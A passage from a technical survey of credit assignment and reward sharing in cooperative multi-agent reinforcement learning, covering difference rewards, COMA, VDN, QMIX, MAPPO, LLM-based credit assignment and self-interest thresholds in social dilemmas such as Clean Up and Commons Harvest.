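When all three agents clean, each gets a credit of 1.8 − 0.4 = 1.4. An idle agent gets 0, whatever its co-players do. The noise falls only a little because the value of cleaning still depends on the others. If each co-player cleans half the time, an agent needs about a fifth fewer trials to tell cleaning from idling. The three credits add up to 4.2, more than the 1.8 that the team earned, so they can serve as a training signal but not as payments.

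Each agent now gets exact credit, but "nobody cleans" is still an equilibrium. An agent that starts cleaning alone gets −1, which correctly measures its effect on the team. Tumer and Wolpert note that when every agent has found its best action given the others' actions, no single agent can raise the team reward by changing its action, but several agents changing at once still might. In the cleaning game, raising the team reward from 0 to 1.8 requires several agents to change at once. Difference rewards therefore solve the noise problem but not the coordination problem.

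They can also reduce how much an agent has to know. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, agents choose which of seven nights to attend an event. Computing the team reward requires centrally communicating information about all seven nights, and the subtraction removes that need.

Tumer and Wolpert tested the idea on 100 agents, each controlling one faulty measuring device. Each agent chose whether to include its device in a set, and the team tried to bring the set's average error close to zero. Agents trained on the team reward struggled to learn. The best results came from a variant that subtracts the average over the agent's possible actions instead of the result of one default action. With 1,000 agents, this variant's error was up to 20 times smaller than that of a simple search that kept any random change that helped. Agents whose reward used a fixed default action gained no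 more from the additional devices than random selection did.

### Counterfactual baselines

Computing a difference reward usually means simulating the step again for every agent, with that agent's action replaced. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoid the extra simulations and the choice of a default action. Their method, COMA, trains a critic Q(s, a) that takes in the full state and every agent's action, and predicts the team's return. It then computes a separate signal for each agent:

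Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ_b πᵢ(b | oᵢ) Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, b))

The sum is the counterfactual baseline. It is the average of the critic's predictions over all actions b that agent i could have taken, weighted by their probabilities under the agent's policy, with the co-players' actions held fixed.

Suppose an agent in the cleaning game cleans half the time and both co-players have just cleaned. An accurate critic predicts 1.8 if the agent cleans and 0.4 if it doesn't, so the baseline is 1.1. The signal is +0.7 for cleaning and −0.7 for staying idle. If neither co-player has cleaned, the predictions are −1 and 0, the baseline is −0.5, and the signal for cleaning is −0.5.

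Foerster and colleagues show that the baseline doesn't change the average update, so COMA pushes agents in the same average direction as the plain team reward. Agents that start out cleaning one time in ten will still learn to stop cleaning.

COMA's critic takes the co-players' actions as input and has one output for each of the agent's own actions, so a single pass through the network gives everything the formula needs. With seven agents and eight actions each, this critic has eight outputs. A critic with a separate output for every combination of actions would need 8⁷, or about 2.1 million, which is far too many.

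COMA depends on an accurate critic, which is hard to train with a noisy team reward. Foerster and colleagues report that COMA clearly beat other multi-agent actor-critic methods in small StarCraft battles where each unit could see only its surroundings. *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) objects that a critic like COMA's becomes impractical to train with more than a handful of agents.

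### Splitting the team's value

Value decomposition divides up the predicted return of the whole team. In the value-decomposition networks (VDN) of Sunehag and colleagues, each agent has a network that takes in its own observations and gives a value to each of its actions. During training, the program adds up the values of the chosen actions:

Q_team ≈ Q₁(o₁, a₁) + Q₂(o₂, a₂) + … + Qₙ(oₙ, aₙ)

It compares this sum with the return the team reward implies and adjusts all the networks to reduce the difference. No agent needs a reward of its own. After training, each agent picks the action with the highest value in its own network, and together these choices maximise the sum.

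VDN assumes that the team's value is close to a sum of separate parts, which isn't true of the cleaning game. If each agent cleans half the time, the best additive fit gives an agent 0.4 for cleaning and −0.4 for staying idle. With zero, one, two and three agents cleaning, it predicts totals of −1.2, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.2, while the real totals are 0, −1, 0.4 and 1.8. Despite these errors, the agents still choose to clean. If each agent cleans only one time in ten, the best fit values cleaning 0.54 less than staying idle, and all three agents stop cleaning. What VDN learns in this game therefore depends on how often agents clean while they explore.

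QMIX, the method of Rashid and colleagues, replaces the sum with a small mixing network, which combines the agents' values using weights that another network computes from the full state. Those weights can't be negative, so raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. Each agent can therefore still choose its actions using only its own network.

QMIX can't represent cases where an agent's best action depends on what its co-players do at the same step. Cleaning is one, because it helps the team only if somebody else is cleaning too. If agents clean half the time, the best fit that never falls as cleaners are added is −0.75 for zero or one cleaner, 0.4 for two and 1.8 for three. QMIX could therefore match the totals for two and three cleaners exactly, but it would miss the loss that the first cleaner causes. In StarCraft II battles, Rashid and colleagues found that QMIX learned faster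 and performed better than VDN, especially when the team contained different kinds of units.

### A critic with information from every agent

MAPPO (multi-agent PPO) is simpler than COMA. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) defines it as PPO on a shared reward with a value network that can use information about the whole game. Each policy uses only its own agent's observations, and the value network is used only during training. If the value network also uses only one agent's observations, the method is independent PPO, which SocialJax trained on a team reward.

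At each step, MAPPO adds the team's reward to the predicted value of the next state and compares the sum with the predicted value of the current state. It then reinforces the actions that led to a better result than predicted. Fuller information can make the predictions more accurate, which leaves less unexplained variation. But in the standard version every agent gets the same signal, because the reward and the prediction are both shared by the whole team. Foerster and colleagues had criticised this use of a central critic because it doesn't identify which agent's action helped.

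The cleaning game makes the difference visible. Suppose all three agents clean half the time, which gives an average total of 0, and that in one round two clean while the third stays idle:

| Signal | Each cleaner | Idle agent |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Difference reward | 1.4 | 0 |
| COMA | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| MAPPO | 0.4 | 0.4 |

MAPPO reinforces the third agent's choice to stay idle in this round, although the team would have earned 1.4 more if that agent had cleaned. Such errors average out over many rounds. MAPPO therefore relies on a lot of data, while COMA relies on a critic that accurately estimates the value of every joint action.

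*MAPPO-LCR* (2025) builds on MAPPO for public-goods games played on a grid. Its critic takes the choices of all the agents as input.

### Leaving out co-players that an agent can't affect

Some of the rewards in a team's total don't depend on a given agent's actions, and partial reward decoupling removes them from that agent's update. *Learning Cooperative Multi-Agent Policies with Partial Reward Decoupling* (2021) defines an agent's relevant set, which can change at every step, as the agents whose expected future rewards its current action can change. The paper proves that removing everyone else's rewards from the agent's update doesn't alter the update on average.

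Kapoor, Freed and colleagues (2024) combine this idea with MAPPO in *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization*. They train a critic to predict each agent's future rewards from the states and actions of all the agents. An attention mechanism in the critic gives every co-player a weight, and a weight near zero means the co-player's action makes almost no difference to the prediction. When agent i has almost no weight in the prediction for agent j, the method leaves j's rewards out of i's update. A softer version multiplies j's rewards by the weight instead of applying a cut-off.

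In one test, Kapoor and colleagues used 24 agents in three teams of eight. Each agent has to reach a goal and loses reward only if it collides with a member of its own team. After training, the weights between teams were close to zero, as they should have been. If the agents' rewards vary independently and equally, counting only 8 of the 24 rewards removes two thirds of the noise. They also computed updates from the same recorded play with and without the decoupling, and found that decoupling mostly avoided the sudden jumps in variance that MAPPO showed.

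The soft version outperformed all the other methods, including COMA and plain MAPPO, on six of the seven tasks, with five training runs each. QMIX beat it on the remaining task. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method helps less where most agents affect one another.

This limit probably matters in social dilemmas. In Clean Up, a cleaner affects every agent that later eats an apple, so there may be no agents to drop from the cleaner's update. A mistake would also be harmful, as with the filter of Chang and colleagues. If the critic fails to connect cleaning with apples that grow much later, the update will leave out the other agents' harvest.

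The original method requires each agent's individual reward. When a game provides only a team reward, Kapoor and colleagues divide the team's return among the agents in proportion to their average attention weights. They call this a heuristic. Its weakness is that the weights measure how much an agent matters but not whether it helped the team. For example, an agent that has just stripped a patch of apples might get a large share of what the team still earns.

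### VDN and MAPPO in SocialJax

These methods come from research on fully cooperative tasks. In SocialJax, Guo and colleagues tested two of them, MAPPO and VDN, in social dilemmas, training them alongside PPO in nine games. Their baselines did not include COMA or QMIX, both once standard comparisons.

MAPPO performed strongly in Clean Up and Mushrooms. It did worse than PPO trained on team reward in the Partnership map of Commons Harvest and in Gift Refinement, and its training was less stable. VDN beat PPO trained on individual reward, a much weaker baseline than PPO trained on team reward, in Coins, Mushrooms, Arena and all three Commons Harvest maps. It was not reported to beat that weaker baseline in Clean Up, Coop Mining or Gift Refinement.

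Guo and colleagues plot these returns as curves, but they give numbers for cooperative behaviour:

| Game and measure | PPO, individual reward | PPO, team reward | MAPPO | VDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up: river tiles cleaned | 9 | 110 | 134 | 14 |
| Coop Mining: gold mined | 298 | 522 | 571 | 285 |
| Mushrooms: blue mushrooms eaten | 4 | 20 | 23 | 10 |
| Gift Refinement: tokens received | 0.03 | 28 | 20 | 0.01 |
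| Commons Harvest, Partnership: apples left | 1 | 18 | 16 | 27 |
| Coins: coins of own colour | 101 | 164 | 126 | 15 |

VDN agents behaved almost like selfish ones in Clean Up, Coop Mining and Gift Refinement. Guo and colleagues blame VDN's additive formula, which can't capture how agents' actions combine. This explanation fits Clean Up, where the formula favours cleaning only if agents already clean often enough while exploring, and agents acting at random rarely do.

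In Coins, Guo and colleagues write that VDN did better than selfish PPO players, who earned 39. But the VDN players collected 15 coins of their own colour, and because coins of the wrong colour lower the collective return, they could have earned at most 15. The coin count and the return curve can't both describe the same behaviour, so it is unclear how well VDN did in this game.

Guo and colleagues attribute MAPPO's instability to its critic, which must learn from the combined observations of all the agents. The training settings may be another cause. In Clean Up, PPO collected 256,000 steps of play before each round of updates (256 games of 1,000 steps), while MAPPO collected 400 (4 games of 100 steps) and used twice the learning rate. Kapoor and colleagues note that earlier researchers had found PPO needed much larger batches in multi-agent tasks. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate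 the effect of a central critic. MAPPO's good result in Clean Up is more striking given these settings, but its failures in other games may have little to do with the method.

Guo and colleagues trained their MAPPO agents on a team reward, and that reward seems to give the agents their incentive to cooperate. They suggest that the centralised value function provides this incentive, but a value function changes only how precisely an agent can estimate what its actions are worth.

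### Language models as assigners of credit

All of these methods have to work out from experience who contributed what, which is slow when the team is rarely rewarded. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, use a language model's general knowledge instead. Their method works as follows:

1. The researchers describe the task in words, including the moments when the team gains or loses reward.
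2. For a recorded step of play, the language model gets a description from one agent's point of view and judges whether that agent's action helped the team. It repeats this for each agent, so it can approve of one agent's action and disapprove of another's at the same step.
3. A small network learns from many such judgements to score situations.
4. During training, each agent's reward is the rise or fall in its score from one step to the next, or 0 if it stands still.

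If the language model gives contradictory judgements about a pair of situations, the network learns similar scores for both and the reward shrinks toward zero, which limits the damage from unreliable judgements.

Lin and colleagues compared methods on three small cooperative tasks, with three training runs for each method. In Two-Switch, two agents must press two switches to open a door. In Victim-Rubble, one agent clears rubble so that the other can reach injured people. In Pistonball, five pistons move a ball. Agents trained with judgements from GPT-4o reached the best possible return in the first two tasks and learned faster than agents trained with MAPPO, QMIX or VDN on the team reward.

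The best language model varied with the task. Judgements from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 were too noisy to train a useful policy in Two-Switch, but they worked well in Pistonball, where GPT-4o had some trouble with the physics. Asking the same question more than once also helped. In a simulation of Two-Switch, agents failed with one set of judgements that were 70% correct, but reached the best return with four sets that were 80% correct.

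The comparison favours the language model because its instructions included information about the task that the other methods had to discover, such as which pieces of rubble blocked a path. Training also stopped early, and Lin and colleagues report that QMIX and VDN improved much faster after a few hundred thousand more steps. The results are therefore good evidence that the language model speeds up learning, but only weak evidence that it leads to a better final policy.

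The method also gives up the guarantee, which difference rewards provide, that an agent raises the team's return when it raises its own reward. The learned scores reward what the language model considers helpful, which may not help the team. In Victim-Rubble, for example, the researchers replaced the language model with a handwritten rule that one agent should always clear blocked paths first, even when first clearing harmless rubble right beside the agent would have saved a trip. Agents trained on this rule learned slightly more slowly than those trained on GPT-4o's judgements.

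Lin and colleagues tell the language model to assume that the other agents will take the best action for the team, which could matter a great deal in a social dilemma. In the cleaning game, a judge that followed this instruction would rate cleaning favorably even when nobody else cleaned, so "nobody cleans" would no longer be stable. Exact credit can't make that outcome unstable. However, while its co-players are still learning, an agent may keep cleaning even though this lowers its reward. The assumption also gives no guidance when the team has two equally good plans. Lin and colleagues tested only cooperative tasks, so their results don't show whether the instruction would work in Clean Up.

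## How much reward has to be shared

Agents often prefer to cooperate even when they share much less than all of their reward. Sharing less also adds less noise to each agent's training reward, and if the agents have different owners, each owner keeps more of what its agent earned. A designer therefore has reason to look for the smallest amount of sharing that removes the incentive to defect.

### Retained share and sharing ratio

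Reward exchange sets the amount with a single number, the retained share s. Each agent keeps a fraction s of its individual reward and divides the rest equally among its n − 1 co-players, so agent i ends up with:

r′ᵢ = s·rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) · Σ rⱼ

The sum runs over the co-players. If s = 0.4 in a group of seven, an agent that eats an apple keeps 0.4 of the reward and each co-player gets 0.1. At s = 1 nobody shares, and at s = 1/n everyone receives the mean reward.

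Dividing r′ᵢ by s doesn't change what the agent prefers, and it gives rᵢ + w·Σ rⱼ, where w is the sharing ratio:

w = (1 − s) / ((n − 1)s)

In the group of seven, w = 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, so an agent values a co-player's apple a quarter as much as its own. The retained share s that gives this ratio falls as the group grows, from 0.8 for two agents to 0.4 for seven and 0.04 for a hundred.

### The threshold in the donation game

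In the donation game under reward exchange, a cooperator bears only s of its cost c and receives 1 − s of the benefit b that it gives the other player, so cooperating changes its reward by (1 − s)b − sc. This is positive when:

s < b/(b + c), or equivalently w > c/b

With b = 3 and c = 1, a player gets more by cooperating than by defecting when s is below 0.75 or w is above 1/3. At exactly s = 0.75, it gets 2 if the other player cooperates and 0 if the other defects, whichever action it chooses. At s = 0.7, it gets 0.2 more by cooperating. Each player therefore has to give away more than a quarter of its reward, compared with half under a team reward.

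The same reasoning works in other games. If defecting raises an agent's reward by g and lowers its co-players' total reward by h, the agent does better by cooperating when w > g/h. If g and h depend on what the others do, the threshold is the largest value of g/h. The share of its own reward that an agent keeps at that threshold is the self-interest level, s*, which Willis and colleagues introduced for one-shot games. They argue that repeating a game a known number of times leaves s* unchanged, because nothing a player does in the last round can affect later play, and the same then holds for the round before it.

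They calculate s* = 3/4 for a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same incentives as the donation game, and 2/3 for their versions of Chicken and Stag Hunt. The Prisoner's Dilemma needs the least sharing, even though it is the only one of these games where defecting always gives a player more reward, because s* depends on how strong the temptation to defect is at its worst, not on how often it arises. In both their Chicken and their Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 1, but the other player loses 2 in Chicken and 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The larger the other player's loss, the more a given amount of sharing discourages defection.

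(In a grid game like Clean Up, nobody can write down g and h, so researchers have to measure the threshold with learning agents.)

### Does cooperation get harder in larger groups?

In the linear public goods game, each of n players has one unit, which it can keep or put into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by k, a number between 1 and n, and divides the result equally among all players. Each contribution thus returns k/n to everyone, including the contributor. Under reward exchange, the fractions that a player receives of everyone's rewards add up to 1, so this return raises its reward by k/n. Giving up the unit costs it only s. Contributing therefore pays when:

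s < k/n, or equivalently w > (n − k)/(k(n − 1))

The effect of adding players depends on what happens to k:

| Players | k = 2: s must be below | k = 2: w must be above | k/n = 0.5: s must be below | k/n = 0.5: w must be above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

With k fixed at 2, a contribution always produces two units, so each agent's part of them shrinks as the group grows. The required w rises only toward 1/2, so no agent ever has to value a co-player's reward more than about half as much as its own. The retained share has to fall toward zero because each agent has more co-players to share with, so a small retained share doesn't mean cooperation is almost hopeless in a large group.

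If k/n instead stays at 0.5 as n grows, each contribution is still worth 0.5 to every player, as with a light that everyone can use. The threshold on s then stays the same, and the required w falls almost to zero.

Cooperation gets harder as the group grows in some games but not in others, and how much harder it seems depends on the measure. The retained share matters most to owners who have to hand rewards over. For training, w is usually more informative, since multiplying an agent's whole reward by a constant doesn't change its preferences. Commons Harvest probably resembles the game with fixed k, because the loss of apples from one agent's overharvesting is spread over more agents as the group grows.

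A game can also have several thresholds. In their paper on Markov games, Willis and colleagues give an example where the first part of each contribution has a higher multiplier than the rest. Suppose four players face a multiplier of 3 on the first 0.4 units each contributes and 2 on anything above that. If s is above 0.75, they contribute nothing. If s is between 0.5 and 0.75, they each contribute 0.4 units, and if it is below 0.5, they contribute everything. A group that shares too little for full cooperation may therefore still get part of the benefit.

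### Sharing more with some co-players than with others

In reward exchange, each agent gives every co-player the same share of its reward, which is wasteful if only some co-players affect that agent. Willis and colleagues therefore also let each agent choose how much to give each co-player. Their general self-interest level, g*, is the largest share for which some arrangement makes cooperation dominant while every agent keeps at least that share of its own reward.

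In one three-player game, a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives 3 to the next player in a circle. Under reward exchange, s can be at most 3/5. If each player instead shares only with the player whose cooperation benefits it, everyone can keep 3/4 of their reward. A cooperator then bears 3/4 of its loss and receives a quarter of the 3 it produces, so it breaks even, as in the two-player game. If cooperation gives 1.5 to each co-player, choosing whom to share with doesn't help, and g* is also 3/5.

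To find the best arrangement, Willis and colleagues use a linear program, a standard method for maximising a quantity subject to linear constraints. It searches over a table of the fractions that each agent gives to every other, and maximises the smallest retained share under these conditions:

- No fraction is negative, and each agent's fractions add up to 1, so the transfers neither create nor destroy reward.
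- For every agent, and every combination of choices by its co-players, cooperating earns at least as much after transfers as defecting.

The second condition produces n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ inequalities, which is 12 for three players and over a million for 17. On a laptop, the program took 0.02 seconds with eight players and 86 seconds with 17. Writing down the payoffs of a 30-player game would take about 30 billion numbers. But for small games without an obvious pattern, the program can find arrangements that would be tedious to work out by hand. In one such game with three players, equal sharing required each player to keep no more than 36%, barely more than the 33% they would keep under a team reward, while the best unequal arrangement let everyone keep 49%.

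Willis and colleagues also built larger dilemmas from graphs, where each player chooses once and plays that choice against everyone it is connected to. The table gives the most that players can keep if there are 100 of them and each connection is the Prisoner's Dilemma above:

| Who affects whom | Equal sharing (s*) | Unequal sharing (g*) |
|---|---|---|
| Each player affects one other, in a circle | 0.03 | 0.75 |
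| Everyone affects everyone equally | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Everyone affects everyone, but neighbours most | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| One "tycoon" plays with all the others, who play only with the tycoon | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Equal sharing gives the same result on every graph because the ratio of gain to harm, which is also the required w, is always 1/3. As the number of players grows, w therefore stays at 1/3 while s* falls toward zero.

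When each player's actions affect its nearest neighbours most, it only has to give part of its reward to its two nearest neighbours. The reward it receives from them is enough to make it cooperate, even though it receives nothing from the players further away who also benefit. The number of transfers per player therefore stays at two as the group grows.

The tycoon has to give every other player a reason to cooperate, which limits how much everyone can keep. With seven players, the tycoon keeps 1/3 of its reward and gives 1/9 to each of the others. Each of them keeps 1/3 of their own reward and must give the tycoon at least 1/9, which leaves 5/9. They can't keep this remainder, because they would then need a larger share from the tycoon to go on cooperating. Willis and colleagues suggest giving such leftovers to an extra party, "the lawyer", who passes them on only to players who cooperated.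 This returns some of the reward without making defection attractive. Because there is reward left over, the smallest sufficient transfers don't determine how the players should divide the gains.

Unequal transfers can settle who should defect in Too Many Cooks in Prison, the three-player game where total reward is highest when exactly one player defects. In the arrangement Willis and colleagues found, the chosen defector keeps 3/11 of its reward and gives 4/11 to each of the others. The other two each keep 3/11 of their own reward and give 8/11 to each other. Defecting is then dominant for the chosen player, and cooperating is dominant for the other two. The defector earns 4 before transfers but ends up with 1.1, while each cooperator ends up with 3.0, so the players might well disagree over who should defect.

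### The selfishness level

Apt and Schäfer (2011) define a similar measure, the selfishness level, in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*. They add α times the total payoff to each player's own payoff. A game's selfishness level is the smallest α at which some outcome with the highest possible total is a Nash equilibrium in which no player randomises. It equals a player's gain from leaving that outcome divided by the resulting fall in the total. In the donation game, a defector gains 1 and the total falls by 2, so the level is 1/2.

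Since different papers weight rewards differently, the same threshold can appear as several numbers:

| Measure | What each agent maximises | Threshold in the donation game |
|---|---|---|
| Retained share, s | s × own reward + (1 − s) × co-players' mean | 0.75 |
| Sharing ratio, w | Own reward + w × co-players' total | 0.33 |
| Selfishness level, α | Own reward + α × everyone's total | 0.5 |

To convert α into a sharing ratio, one can use w = α/(1 + α).

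Willis and colleagues object that Apt and Schäfer don't explain where the added reward comes from. But Apt and Schäfer also describe a version that divides every payoff by 1 + αn, which keeps the total unchanged. In the donation game, this gives each player 0.75 of its own payoff and 0.25 of the other's, the same split as under reward exchange.

Adding players also raises or lowers the selfishness level, depending on the game. In the public goods game with k = 2, it rises from 0.5 with four players to 0.9 with 20. In an n-player Prisoner's Dilemma where each cooperator pays 1 and gives 3 to every co-player, it falls from 0.5 with two players to about 0.06 with seven. Apt and Schäfer conclude that this Prisoner's Dilemma becomes less acute as players join. Measured by s, it doesn't change, because the threshold is 0.75 for any number of players.

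A more important difference is that Apt and Schäfer use a looser standard, which requires only one good equilibrium. In the cleaning game with three agents, "all clean" meets this standard once each agent keeps no more than 80% of its reward, because no agent then gains by stopping. No amount of equal sharing meets the stricter standard of Willis and colleagues, because "nobody cleans" remains an equilibrium even under a full team reward.

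Apt and Schäfer considered requiring every equilibrium to be optimal, but found that this often makes the selfishness level infinite. In their example, both players get 1 if they both choose A, and 0 otherwise. Both choosing B is an equilibrium however much the players care about the total reward, because neither can improve the outcome by switching alone.

### When the selfishness level is infinite

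Even under the looser standard, the level is infinite in some games. In Apt and Schäfer's version of the tragedy of the commons, each player takes a fraction x of a resource and receives a payoff of x × (1 − the total fraction taken). The group does best when the players together take half the resource.

Suppose two players take 0.25 each. If one takes 0.26 instead, it gains 0.0024 and the total falls by 0.0001, so the gain is 24 times the harm. If it takes 0.251, the gain is 249 times the harm. The smaller the excess, the larger the gain relative to the harm, so for every finite α, a player still benefits from taking some small excess. Apt and Schäfer interpret this to mean that no amount of involvement in the group's welfare will get the players to choose a social optimum.

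That is right about the exact optimum, but partial sharing still helps a great deal. Suppose 20 players each put a weight of w on one another's payoffs. In the equilibrium where they all take equal amounts and leave some of the resource, selfish players (w = 0) get only 18% of the best possible total. With w = 0.5 they get 90%, and with w = 0.9 they get 99.8%. The selfishness level is still infinite because it requires the exact optimum, however small the shortfall. It therefore makes such games look much worse than they are for a designer who can accept a small loss.

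### How sharing can make the worst equilibrium worse

More sharing can do harm when a game has several equilibria, though it has done none so far. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) studies games where players try to keep costs low and partly care about the total cost. The paper's altruism level is the same number as w.

In one example, ten players each choose one of two facilities, and the users of a facility split its cost equally. One facility costs 1 and the other costs 20. If everyone uses the expensive one, each pays 2. A selfish player would switch to the cheap facility and pay only 1, but the other nine would then pay 2 more in total because they still have to cover the full 20. With w = 0.5, the player counts this as a loss of 1, which cancels out its saving. It therefore has no reason to switch, and the group goes on paying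 20, although it would pay only 1 in total if everyone used the cheap facility.

With ten selfish players, the worst equilibrium in such cost-sharing games can cost at most ten times the optimum. That limit rises to 20 times the optimum with w = 0.5 and 100 times with w = 0.9. Under a full team reward there is no limit, because a player who switches alone always adds 1 to the total bill. Players who care about the total therefore have to leave the bad arrangement together, whereas selfish players would have left it one at a time.

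Chen and colleagues attribute the general pattern to altruistic players being more reluctant to change plans. One player's change can affect many others, and an altruistic player gives those effects more weight. More outcomes are therefore stable, including some very bad ones. The best equilibrium also tends to improve, because good outcomes that a selfish player would have abandoned become stable.

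The same thing happens in linear congestion games, where players choose routes and the delay on each road rises in proportion to its traffic, apart from a fixed delay. Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2010), in *The Impact of Altruism on the Efficiency of Atomic Congestion Games*, showed that the worst equilibrium can cost up to (5 + 4w)/(2 + w) times the optimum. Chen and colleagues add that the best equilibrium costs at most 2/(1 + w) times the optimum:

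| Sharing ratio w | Worst equilibrium, relative to the optimum | Best equilibrium, relative to the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Up to 2.5 | At most 2 |
| 0.5 | Up to 2.8 | At most 1.33 |
| 1 | Up to 3 | 1 |

These figures describe the worst possible game of this kind, so they don't mean that sharing makes a typical road network slower. Repeating the game doesn't by itself remove the danger, because the limits for the worst equilibrium also apply, on average, to long repeated play by agents that learn to do at least as well as their best fixed choice would have done.

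In some games, altruism is harmless or helpful even in the worst case. If every player picks a single road from the same set, the limit for the worst equilibrium falls from 1.33 to 1 as w rises from 0 to 1. In games where players add to a common benefit with diminishing returns, the worst equilibrium achieves at least half of the best total, however altruistic the players are.

The harm also can't arise when every act of cooperation raises the total reward and the agents keep less than s*, because cooperating is then the dominant strategy and only one equilibrium remains. The game with two facilities doesn't meet the first condition, because the first player to switch raises the total cost.

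The limit that Chen and colleagues prove for congestion games rises to 7 if some drivers care fully about the total and others not at all, although real cases may never get that bad. Hoefer and Skopalik found in *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* that partly altruistic players may have no stable combination of routes at all, so someone always wants to change route. This can't happen when delays rise linearly with traffic, because players who switch routes one at a time, each to its own advantage, must eventually stop.

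## What partial sharing does in training

Researchers find the self-interest level s* of Clean Up or Commons Harvest by fixing a share, training agents on it and checking whether they cooperate. *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2021) calls training on a mixture of selfish and social reward the simplest way to balance the two.

### Estimating the self-interest level

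Willis and colleagues start with agents that have already learned selfish habits. They train a group on individual reward, adding agents until there are seven, then introduce reward exchange and raise the sharing ratio w in nine steps from 0.05 to 1. The agents train for 18 million steps at each ratio. They chose this unfavourable starting point because if even selfish agents become cooperative at some ratio, there is probably no selfish equilibrium left for them to get stuck in.

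Nobody knows the best possible return in these games, so Willis and colleagues use the highest mean return at any ratio as their reference. They compare the other means with it using Dunnett's test, which compares several groups with one reference group and allows for the number of comparisons. Their estimate of s* is the largest retained share whose mean return is not significantly lower than the reference, with a p-value threshold of 0.1. The table gives the collective return near that point, plus or minus one standard deviation over five training runs:

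| Sharing ratio w | Retained share s | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 208 ± 231 | – |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 ± 171 | 3,646 ± 416 |
| 0.4 | 0.29 | 540 ± 45 | 4,173 ± 374 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 510 ± 48 | 4,613 ± 439 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 524 ± 30 | 4,289 ± 674 |
| 0.75 | 0.18 | – | 4,313 ± 504 |

In Commons Harvest, some runs recovered at lower ratios than others, which explains the large spread at 0.2 and 0.33. All five had recovered by w = 0.4, so s* lies between 0.29 and 0.33. Each agent then keeps 29% of its reward and gives about 12% to each co-player. In Clean Up, s* lies between 0.25 and 0.29, and w = 0.5 is enough. The change in Clean Up is more gradual because selfish agents with this preparation already clean, though cooperative agents typically start cleaning at a lower pollution level.

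The difference between the two games is less certain than the two ranges suggest. In Clean Up, the p-value at w = 0.4 was 0.06, so the more common threshold of 0.05 would give both games the same estimate. The method also tends to overestimate s* with few runs, because a real shortfall is harder to detect.

Part of the recovery may have come from extra practice, since the agents had trained with some sharing for 90 million steps by the end of the stage at w = 0.4. Willis and colleagues therefore trained new groups at fixed shares, starting from the policy of an agent that had only played alone. Groups on individual reward failed to cooperate. Groups at s* and on a full team reward succeeded, and those at s* did best in both games. Groups that shared slightly less than s* requires also learned to cooperate, but more slowly. Agents without selfish habits may therefore need less sharing than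 the estimates suggest, but Willis and colleagues still recommend s* because a group that shares less might settle into a selfish equilibrium.

### Nine games at five sharing ratios

In SocialJax, Guo and colleagues trained separate groups from scratch at five ratios. The last column gives the smallest ratio that reached at least 95% of the best return, which is their criterion for enough sharing:

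| Game | w = 0 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.75 | w = 1 | Enough sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 | 0.5 |
| Commons Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 | 1 |
| Commons Harvest: Closed | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 | 0.75 |
| Commons Harvest: Partnership | 69 | 136 | 292 | 328 | 342 | 0.75 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 | 0.5 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 | 0.25 |
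| Mushrooms | 232 | 342 | 415 | 410 | 398 | 0.5 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 144 | 233 | 260 | 226 | 227 | 0.5 |

Seven of the nine games need less than full sharing by this criterion, but this does not mean that partial sharing gives them higher returns. Four games have their highest return at w = 0.5, and the advantage over full sharing is large only in Clean Up, where even agents at w = 0.25 earned more than agents on a full team reward. The returns at 0.5 and 0.75 varied a lot (standard deviations of 340 and 410), so the exact location of the peak is uncertain.

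The Coop Mining result is hard to interpret. Guo and colleagues report that agents with partial sharing mined 204 pieces of gold, compared with 298 for selfish agents and 522 for agents under a team reward. Gold is worth eight times as much as iron, so the agents with partial sharing should not have matched the return under a team reward.

Gift Refinement loses the most when agents share less than everything. Guo and colleagues suggest that the incentive to free-ride is particularly strong in this game. Ignoring delay, the incentive is modest, because an agent that gives away a token loses 1 and the recipient gains 3, so any w above 1/3 should make giving worthwhile. But the recipient earns nothing until it consumes the tokens, and the giver discounts that later reward. With γ = 0.99, and ignoring the second refinement, a gift is worthwhile at w = 0.5 only if the recipient consumes the tokens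 within about 40 steps. The limit rises to about 80 steps at w = 0.75 and about 109 under full sharing. Delay could therefore explain why agents kept giving more as w rose well past 1/3.

### Why the results for Commons Harvest differ

Willis and colleagues found that w = 0.4 was enough in Commons Harvest, whereas Guo and colleagues concluded that the Open map needs full sharing. Part of the disagreement comes from the criterion. On the Open map, agents earned 393 ± 21 at w = 0.75 and 420 ± 35 with full sharing. The lower return is 94% of the best, just short of the required 95%, and a significance test on a few runs might not have found a difference.

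This still leaves a gap between 0.4 and 0.75. At w = 0.5, agents on the Open map earned only two thirds of the best return, while Willis and colleagues' agents had already reached their best performance.

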